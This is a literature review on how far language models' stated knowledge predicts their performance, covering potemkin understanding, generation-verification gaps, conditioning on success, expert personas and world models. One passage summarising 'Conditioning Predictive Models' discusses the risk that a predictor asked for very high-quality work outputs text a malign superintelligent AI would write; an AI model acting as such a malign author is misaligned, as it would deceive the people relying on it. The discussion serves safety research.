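A model's ability to state a rule is even weaker evidence that it can apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by arguing that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

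"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an *interpretation* of a concept as a function that marks every relevant string as valid or invalid. Exactly one interpretation is correct. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings chosen so that if an interpretation a human might hold is correct on the whole set, it is correct everywhere. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it is correct on a keystone but wrong about another relevant string. The name comes from the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

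The main experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, generating new examples under constraints (such as a game with a set number of players in which a certain player has a dominant strategy), and editing examples to make them fit or not fit the concept.

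The published failure rates are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error so that random guessing, which is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question, would score 1. The models therefore got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong, not 55%. The table below shows the classification error without the doubling.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
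|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly said that they didn't. The averages don't show whether models are generally better at recognition than production, though. The models were wrong less often when classifying than when generating, but correcting for guessing reverses the order.

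Some of these failures may have little to do with understanding. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar failure: DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Models receive text as tokens rather than letters, so knowing how to count isn't enough. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its thinking, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. Rhymes and syllables may cause similar trouble.

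Mancoridis and colleagues suspected a deeper problem, that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. To test this, they had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. After undoing the doubling in the paper's scores, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 2% of the time. Conflicting versions could explain many of GPT-4o's failures. They are a less likely explanation for DeepSeek-R1's, since it rarely contradicted itself but still failed 39% of the generation tasks.

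An online critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study had no human baseline. Both points are fair. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but those examples don't tell us how often people would fail the same tasks. Some labels are also debatable, because experts had to decide which psychological biases appeared in 40 Reddit posts. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that such comparisons are often uneven anyway, with people getting instructions and practice trials that models don't. (The critique also halves the failure rates for generating and editing, which is a mistake, because only the classification figures had been doubled.)

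A human baseline would matter a great deal to the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't, but much less to whether a correct definition is good evidence that a model can apply the concept. If people also failed 40% of the time after giving a correct definition, the definition would be poor evidence for them too, and the model would still get four in ten examples wrong.

The seven models are old, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the same kind of failure still occurs. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro problems set in worlds with invented physics, where a quantity decays exponentially by the second. Models that failed typically named the invented rule correctly but then calculated the answer with a formula from ordinary physics. This is a harder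 test than defining a haiku, because the model has to override formulas that appear throughout its training data. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a related split between calculating a mechanical limit and rejecting a case that exceeds it.

### Models that write better than they judge

The failures so far have mostly been of production. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued that generative models are instead weaker at understanding. They thought that models, which learn by reproducing expert text, might learn to write such text without understanding it equally well. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that studies of people tend to find comprehension ahead of production.

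Their hypothesis is that when a model and a person generate equally well, the person will understand the material better by a clear margin. A model could therefore fit the hypothesis even if it judged better than it wrote, as long as a person with the same writing ability judged better still.

"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. The models wrote responses, which crowd workers graded, and separately picked the correct response from several candidates. On ten datasets, at least one model wrote better responses than people but was worse at picking the correct one. On seven of those, this was true of both models. The models picked much less accurately when the wrong candidates were harder to rule out. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 chose the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong ones were obviously off topic, but 19% of the time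 when they were subtly wrong, while people were consistently accurate.

West and colleagues also asked models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one. The human baseline is weaker here because the researchers assumed, without testing it, that people could answer such questions about their own stories.

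This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's wrong answers are random, like the off-topic summaries, while someone carefully chose the hard ones to mislead. Writers can also stay within what they know. A student who writes correct but simple French may be unable to find the mistake in someone else's complicated sentence. Similarly, a model can write a good summary without being able to detect every subtle error a summary could contain.

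### Where the gap closes

More recent work calls the difference between producing a good answer and recognising one the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds. A *factual* gap is the difference between recalling a name and confirming it, a *computational* gap is the difference between factoring a number and checking the factors, and an *aesthetic* gap is the difference between writing great prose and recognising it. An explanation of a tax letter could suffer from all three, since it needs the right rule, the right sum and a clear style.

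Davidson and colleagues studied this question for factual knowledge by inventing facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. They fine-tuned eight open models on statements of these facts and tested them throughout training. The models consistently got better at verifying the facts before they got better at generating them, and for part of the training a model could verify facts well above chance while generating almost none of them. The gap usually closed with more training, although the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the ability to generate the original facts collapsed while the ability to verify them declined more slowly.

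The order reversed when the researchers changed a fact. After training on the new version, the models produced the new answer and effectively stopped producing the old one, but they accepted both as correct when asked to verify them.

They then tested models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on real records. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, an average error rate of 16%. Doubling that to correct for guessing gives 32%, well below the 50% error rate for producing scores, so GPT 5.4's advantage at checking isn't just the result of an easier test format.

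Whether the gap closes seems to depend on how much people have written about a fact. Both model families exceeded 90% accuracy on closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, which are very widely reported. For winning lottery numbers, the gap didn't fully close for any year. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve generation, and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones had wider gaps. The models were also worse at rejecting plausible mistakes. They were less likely to reject a wrong Billboard chart position for a song if the song had held that position a week earlier or later.

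Recognition can also help a model produce good answers while it is still better at recognizing them than producing them. The model makes many attempts, and a judge picks one that passes. This is the trial-and-error method for factoring, except that a language model's guesses are usually much better than random. How well it works depends on how often the attempts succeed. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good attempts and rejects 95% of bad ones. If 30% of attempts are good, about 89% of those the judge accepts will be good. If only 1% are good, about 16% will be, because there are so many bad attempts that the ones the judge wrongly accepts outnumber the good ones it accepts.

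*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures this loss directly and, confusingly, gives it the same name. It defines the gap as the share of questions for which at least one of several attempts is correct, minus the share for which the judge selects a correct one. A large gap in this sense means the model can produce correct answers but the judge can't reliably pick them out.

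Assuming a 95% judge is probably also too optimistic. A model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible, as with the spouse's birthday, and it may make the same mistake repeatedly. If it has learned the wrong tax rule, it may repeat that rule in every explanation of the tax letter.

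## What happens when a model is asked for the output of someone who succeeds?

Generating many attempts and picking one works only if something can judge them. A more direct approach is to describe success in the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell did this by introducing a French sentence with a line about a masterful translator. This is the most literal application of the idea that a model can produce what it can represent. If it can represent text written by an expert who got the task right, the user should be able to get that text by asking for it.

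A text predictor answers such a request by *conditioning*, which means predicting what would come next given that a stated fact is true. This differs from choosing an action that would make the fact true. If we learn that a stranger won the lottery, we can infer that they bought a ticket, but buying a ticket is still very unlikely to make someone rich.

### A gamble that a perfect predictor loses

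Suppose people can choose between two actions. The safe one always pays 5. The risky one pays 10 with probability 0.1 and loses 10 otherwise. A user asks a perfect predictor, which has unlimited records of these choices and their returns, what someone did given that "the return was 10". The safe action never pays 10, so the predictor always correctly answers that the person took the risky one. But a user who copies that choice gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 on average, 13 less than the safe action pays.

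Bayes' rule shows where this comes from:

**P(action | success) = P(action) × P(success | action) / P(success)**

The prediction weights how often people take each action by how often that action leads to the stated success. The formula doesn't include how bad the outcome is when an action fails. More data can't help, because the prediction is already exact. The predictor would still predict the risky action even if only one person in a thousand took it.

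The predictor does better when the request is more modest. It always picks the safe action when given "the return was 5". When given only that the person made money, and assuming that half the people gambled, it picks the safe action 10 times out of 11 and its return averages about 3.8.

Researchers have studied this problem in *return-conditioned learning*. A program trains on records of past behaviour, each labelled with the total reward it earned, and the user then asks for behaviour that goes with a high reward. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example in which one action always earns a reward of 1 and two others are gambles. When asked for a reward of 1, the program takes the certain option two-thirds of the time. Otherwise it takes a gamble that can earn 1 but averages −2.5, so its overall average is −0.17.

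They also prove, more generally, that a program that perfectly fits its data will reliably reach a stated goal if and only if knowing that someone reached the goal gives no extra information about how the world responded to that person's actions. In the gamble, knowing that someone reached the goal reveals that the bet won.

Their remedy is to group the records by what the person did, not by how lucky the person was, and relabel each record with its group's average return. In the gamble above, every risky record would get −8 and every safe one 5, so a request for 5 would produce the safe action. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised scores from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048.

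A model asked for the output of someone who succeeded can give a bad answer when that success depended on something the person couldn't have known. An investment newsletter that made its readers ten times their money probably recommended a very risky bet, so even an accurate prediction of its text would be bad advice. Translation and arithmetic don't have this problem because getting them right doesn't depend on luck.

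### When asking for success works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give conditions under which the user gets roughly what they ask for. Each step of a task earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the user lowers the target as rewards come in. With unlimited data:

**requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²**

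- **ε** is the highest probability that an action turns out differently from usual.
- **α** is the share of records that achieved the requested return, for whichever starting point has the lowest share.
- **H** is the number of steps.

In a one-step task with a 1% chance of a surprise, the shortfall is at most 0.04 if half of the records achieved the requested return. If only 1% did, the bound is 1.02, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 1. If there are no surprises and some records achieved the best possible return, asking for that return produces the best possible behaviour.

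That helps with a task like translation, but real data is limited. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task with no randomness in which the number of records needed grows as 10 to the power of H/2, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about ten billion records. Conditioning also can't, in general, combine a good beginning from one record with a good ending from another. In their experiments, it did badly on records of aimless wandering in a maze but well on a small set of good but imperfect human demonstrations.

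Another of their examples is closer to asking for an expert's text. Suppose 1% of people use a method that works 99% of the time, and everyone else uses one that works 1% of the time. The two groups then produce equal numbers of successes. A perfect predictor asked for the method of someone who succeeded therefore gives the experts' method half the time, and a user who follows its answer succeeds 50% of the time. This is far below the experts' 99%, but above the success rate of about 2% the user would get by asking for the method of a random person.

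So conditioning on success can help a lot even when it falls well short of the best available behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar case in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) for much more powerful predictors, which people might use to produce plans for reducing the risks of AI. They argue that conditioning a predictor on a good outcome can do substantially better than just hoping for one.

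They add the condition that the predictor must assign a low probability, well under 50%, to a malign superintelligent AI already existing, since otherwise it may predict text that such an AI would write. They also warn that asking for more always means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk. Suppose a predictor assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI wrote a certain document. If an AI is twice as likely as a human to write one of the requested quality, the chance rises to only 0.2%. If a user who wants the work of a brilliant human asks for something so good that an AI is 500 times as likely as a human to write it, the chance rises to about 33%.

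### An expert who had seen the test result

Experts often have information about a case that the model lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model imitating such an expert can generate the missing information itself and then treat it as evidence.

Suppose a doctor treats patients with sore throats, 20% of whom have a bacterial infection. After reading each patient's test result, the doctor prescribes antibiotics to 95% of those with a bacterial infection and to 5% of the others. The doctor's notes give the symptoms, then the prescription, then the test result. A model trained on these notes has to write one for a new patient who hasn't been tested.

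The model prescribes antibiotics about 23% of the time, because the doctor did. In the doctor's notes, 83% of the patients who got antibiotics had a bacterial infection (0.19 out of 0.23). So after the model prescribes antibiotics, it reports a positive test 83% of the time. But there was no test, and this patient's chance of having a bacterial infection is still 20%.

The doctor's prescription is evidence about the infection because the doctor had seen the result, but the model's isn't, because the model had only the symptoms. Ortega and colleagues express this with the notation *do*, which marks an action that someone imposes from outside the process that normally produces it. P(infection | antibiotics) is 83%, but P(infection | do(antibiotics)) is 20%. An ordinary text predictor uses the first probability whether the doctor or the model wrote the prescription.

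Later evidence may not correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a model imitating an expert who knows which of five slot machines is best. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. The model doesn't know which machine is best. In one run, machine 1 was best, but the model played machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won only five times.

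An expert is six times as likely to pick a given machine if it is the best one, and a loss is only a third as likely on the best machine as on another. If the model treats its own pick as an expert's, picking machine 3 and losing doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best, because 6 × 1/3 = 2. This explains why losing didn't make the model switch machines. In three further runs, the researchers had the model learn only from the payouts, not from its own picks. In all three, it had mostly settled on the best machine by the end.

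Asking for success can make this worse. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on the goal also gives false information about hidden circumstances. If a user writes "the patient recovered quickly on the treatment below", the sentence serves as false evidence about the patient's infection, which the user knows nothing about. Something similar happens with birthdays a model hasn't memorised. A person who knows the date would never write "I don't know", so asking for that person's answer rules out the only valid response the model could give. The request gives no information about which date is right, so the model has to guess.

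The simplest solution is to supply the missing information. If the prompt includes the test result, the prescription adds no further information, and the two probabilities are the same. Ortega and colleagues say the problem may be negligible wherever the prompt reveals most of what the expert knew. They also describe a training method that removes the problem, in which the model makes its own choice and an expert then shows what they would have done at that point. Old records aren't enough for this method because they don't show how the expert would have continued after the model's choice.

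### Labelling the training data

A developer can also label which text is good during training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models of 124 million parameters on text in which an automatic scorer had marked each sentence or line of code as good or bad. The models still learned from the bad text, but the researchers put the "good" marker in the prompt when generating output. The average toxicity score of that output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. The method also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a Python style guide.

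Those experiments were about avoiding undesirable text. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) also used labels to improve mathematics and code. They had another language model score each document's writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, then put a label from "low" to "high" in front of the document. The results below are for models with 7.5 billion parameters trained from scratch, with labels only on the mathematics and code.

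| Test | Ordinary training | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| Average of all tests | 43.1 | 48.7 |

In a related experiment, Cui and colleagues continued training an existing model on labelled data. When tested without a label in the prompt, it did about as well as a model that had never seen labels. With the label, it reached the same scores as ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less computation, even counting the computation used for labelling. The gains were smaller in later fine-tuning, perhaps because the fine-tuning data was already high quality.

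This is strong evidence for the literal version of the inference, since the model did better when the prompt asked for high quality. It also shows that the model didn't use everything it had learned until asked. But the setting is favourable, because a judge can see most of these qualities by reading the document, so documents rarely get a high label through luck or hidden information. The label also means the same thing in the prompt as it did in training.

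### "You are a world-class expert"

Most users can't label the training data, but they can begin a prompt with "You are an expert physicist." Researchers call such a role a *persona*. A persona should help less than a trained label, probably in part because anyone on the internet can claim to be an expert, so the claim is weaker evidence that good text will follow.

On factual questions, expert personas mostly don't help. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 198 doctorate-level science questions and 300 questions from engineering, law and chemistry, with 25 attempts at each. No expert persona reliably improved any model's score on the science questions, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the engineering, law and chemistry questions, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved significantly, with a gain of 8.9 percentage points with an engineering expert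 persona.

Low-knowledge personas, such as a layperson or a toddler, often lowered scores, and all three in the study did so for OpenAI's o4-mini. However, the "young child" persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the science questions by 9.8 points, which Basil and colleagues treat as a quirk of that model. So a model can leave out knowledge to fit a character, but it can't add knowledge it doesn't have. The baseline prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the study may slightly understate what a persona adds to a prompt with no description at all.

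Longer descriptions don't seem to solve the problem. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, gave Gemini 3.8 Flash profiles of scientific professions, typically about 2,500 words long, with advice on methods, tools and common mistakes. Across nine sets of science questions, accuracy with the profiles was 0.6 points lower than with "You are a helpful assistant", a difference that could be due to chance, and each answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. On 60 bioinformatics problems that required software tools, the model solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% without it.

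Much of that ten-point drop came from attempts that ran out of tokens or time, because the long profile used up part of the token limit on every turn. In the first of three runs, about 88% of the attempts that finished succeeded either way. A user with higher token and time limits might therefore see little harm from the long profile, but there is no sign that it helps.

In some older and smaller models, personas made factual recall worse. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. Personas also made models worse at coding, but better at writing, role-play and extracting information from a text. On one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of attacks that a model refused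 from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with behaviour learned in instruction training, such as tone, format and refusals, but interfere with recalling facts.

Other results are more favourable. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert personas helped or made no significant difference in at least 78% of tasks for every model. But the models were also sensitive to irrelevant persona details, such as a name or a favourite colour, which lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

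*Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) reports no consistent gains overall, though stronger models tended to benefit more. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports 12–44% higher accuracy across 20 models. Its prompts combined a role with a request to reason step by step, so the role may account for only a small part of the gain.

Personas have a clearer effect on open-ended answers, where they change the kind of answer the model writes. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions and another model grade the answers out of 5. With a well-matched expert role, the score for expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy barely changed. The role made answers slightly better when people wanted advice, especially on medicine and psychology,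 and worse when they wanted a concept explained. "You are a senior tax lawyer" could be a poor choice for the letter from the tax office, because an elderly parent needs clarity more than depth.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to real requests with and without the role the user had assigned. One user wanted a way to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the answer described a generic statistical method. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the answer dealt with the shortage of positive cases and warned that the usual fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. The model evidently had this knowledge already but didn't use it without the role.

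The same words can make a model worse at following other instructions. Ji and colleagues added requirements that a program could check, such as a fixed number of sentences or a ban on commas. The table shows the changes for five of the eight models, in percentage points, when the prompt included a role.

| Model | Expert depth | Following every checkable instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |
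| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |

Answers with a role also tended to contain slightly more claims that were specific but unsupported by the prompt, though the increase disappeared once Ji and colleagues accounted for the greater length of the answers. They examined 321 such claims by the largest Qwen model and found that about a third were statistics and a quarter were names of people, organisations or other entities. They didn't check whether the claims were false. This resembles the doctor's note, since real experts cite figures they have looked up, and a model imitating them may produce a figure without looking anything up.

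In simulated conversations, the Qwen models' scores for avoiding unsupported claims also fell by 7 to 8 points between the first and second turns and never fully recovered. This pattern is consistent with models treating their own inventions as evidence. But the score at each turn covered the whole conversation so far, so a statistic invented in the first answer could keep lowering the score even if the model never used it again.

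## Does acting well require a world model, and is a world model enough?

A model that imitates an expert can write the expert's figures without having done the work behind them. One reason to hope this problem will fade is Reynolds and McDonell's argument that a good enough predictor of text must contain models of people and of the physical world. Whether we can infer that a model can produce what it can represent depends partly on whether good performance shows that the model has learned how its domain works, and whether having learned this is enough for good performance.

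### What researchers mean by a world model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses that range from video generators to programs that predict the effects of a robot's actions. *MetaOthello* (2026) gives a working definition from research on the internals of neural networks, in which a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. For a chess model, that state is the position of the pieces. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, the term usually means something that predicts how the state will change after each action. A photograph of a chessboard records the state but doesn't predict what will happen if someone moves the queen.

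There are three common tests:

- **Reading the state.** Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to work out the state from the network's internal activity. Success shows that the information is there, though the output may never use it.
- **Changing the state.** They alter the activity so that it represents a different state, then check whether the output changes to match. If it does, the network was using the information.
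- **Varying the task.** They check whether the answers stay coherent when the model reaches the same state by another route, or when it has to do something new with what it has learned.

### The Othello network

Othello is a board game in which each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip many discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict the next move from such lists, without receiving the board or the rules. The most studied version has 25 million parameters and learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

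The network passes the first two tests. Probes can read the board from its activity, and when researchers changed the board represented there, the predicted moves changed too. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black, white or empty. A probe may therefore fail even when the network represents the board, because researchers looked for it in the wrong terms. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that the network builds and uses the board across several layers, so an edit to one layer may not be enough to change its behaviour.

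People disagree about how the network works out the board. "Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT" describes the network as updating its board and then using it to find legal moves. But researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 found many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. Their best guess was that the network had only these rules, though they couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them.

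Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue for the world model. They trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy, and that they learned very similar features. The board representation is therefore not specific to one network, but we still don't know how each network computes it. The two sides may not be in conflict, because a large set of local rules that together give the right board is still a world model by the definition in "MetaOthello".

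The difference could matter in unusual positions, where a general procedure for flipping discs would still work but a local rule might not cover the situation. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. They could also tell from the network's activity whether a move had broken a rule, and whether the fault was an occupied square, a failure to trap any discs, or playing out of turn. The network has therefore learned a lot about the rules, though it doesn't follow them perfectly.

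### From the good regulator theorem to general agents

Othello is only one game. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed to have proved something much more general, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports the main criticisms of Conant and Ashby's theorem: its definitions of "model" and "good" are loose, and its proof doesn't clearly establish the famous claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Under strong assumptions, the proof does show that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby count this set of responses as a model. But the response could be the same in every state, so a heater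 that is always on could count as a model of the weather.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a cleaner version, in which an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. This result is about how an observer can describe the regulator, and doesn't show that the regulator has learned how its environment actually works.

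*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a much stronger result for agents that can achieve many different goals. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities.

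The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. These can be combined into longer goals, in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either fix a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

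The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy a *regret bound*:

**P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)**

If the best possible robot would fix the machine or report it 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can estimate every probability in its environment, with an error of at most:

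**√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )**

Here P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state. If P is 50% and δ is 0.1, the estimate can be off by up to 25 percentage points for goals of depth 10, 7.5 points for depth 100 and 2.4 points for depth 1,000. Even an agent that often fails needs an accurate model for long goals. With δ = 0.9 and depth 1,000, the error is at most about 7 points.

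### Getting the model out of the agent

The proof works by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with some unknown probability. The researcher sets a goal that the agent can achieve in either of two ways:

- press button A, then pull the lever 100 times and have the gate open at most 60 times
- press button B, then pull the lever 100 times and have the gate open more than 60 times

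The agent can't control how often the gate opens, so it should press the button for the more likely result. The researcher notes which button it presses, then repeats the question with 61, 62 and so on. If the gate opens 70% of the time, a perfect agent will press B for every number up to 69 and switch to A at 70. From the switch, the researcher can infer the probability to within about one percentage point without looking inside the agent. An imperfect agent may press the wrong button when the two results are almost equally likely, so its choices only narrow the probability to a range.

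The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which only ever have to achieve something with their very next action. Suppose such an agent has to turn on a light with one of two switches. It needs to know which switch is more likely to work, but not how likely, so it will behave the same way whether the switches work 90% and 20% of the time or 51% and 50% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals reveals nothing definite about the probabilities.

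An agent can also satisfy the theorem's conditions and contain almost no information about a rare event. If the event happens 0.1% of the time, with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 100, the theorem permits an error of nearly 0.5 percentage points, almost five times the event's probability.

One objection is that the goals in the proof are very close to direct questions about the probabilities. An agent that can choose well between "at most 69 times" and "more than 69 times" has more or less passed a test of what it is supposed to know according to the theorem. It is much less obvious that a robot good at ordinary repairs would pass. Richens and colleagues show that the agent only needs to be good at n such goals, rather than at every possible goal, and they think many other sets of goals would also work, but they haven't shown that everyday tasks would.

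Their experiments suggest that the assumptions can also be relaxed in practice. They trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the proof's guarantee didn't apply. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. Randomising doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment, although it makes the estimate from the agent's choices less accurate.

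### The theorem doesn't work in reverse

By the theorem, an agent that dependably achieves many long goals must have the information needed for a world model. The theorem doesn't establish the converse, that an agent with a world model will achieve its goals. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, "not its specific use", and they point out that an agent with a good model could still perform badly because it plans badly.

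In principle, an accurate model is enough to work out the best plan for any well-defined goal, but doing so may be extremely hard. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can predict exactly what each move will do to the board and still lose every game. Similarly, checking a number's proposed factors is easy, but finding them can be hard. In Kalai and colleagues' theorem, good production implies good recognition, but not the reverse.

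*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents a world model to simulate the results of their actions, but the agents hesitated, analysed too much and misinterpreted the simulations. In contrast, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, found that the strong chess program Leela represents the best moves later in the game, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions. So a network can learn to look ahead, but an agent with a good simulator won't necessarily use it well.

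The theorem also requires good performance on a wide range of long goals, which is much more than most users see. Someone who has read one good explanation of a tax letter hasn't tested the model on such a range of goals, so the theorem gives them no reason to think a world model produced the explanation.

### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a network can produce good outputs without a coherent world model. They trained networks to give turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Some networks learned from the shortest routes and others from random ones. The data contained only compass directions, so a network would have to infer the map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

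The networks did very well by ordinary standards. At least 96% of their routes were valid, and nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, and a probe could identify the current intersection from its activity 91% of the time.

A third test, which gave a very different result, checked whether the networks treated two routes alike if they reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The networks should, because the same continuations are possible from there. The one trained on shortest routes did so only 10% of the time, and the one trained on random routes 50%. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the second network's directions, they had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. Random mistakes can't explain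 this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions gave a map much closer to the real one.

Testing whether the next move is legal can miss such problems. In one version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are almost never full.

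Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each turn, with a certain probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination was still reachable. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
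| 75% | 0% | 74% |

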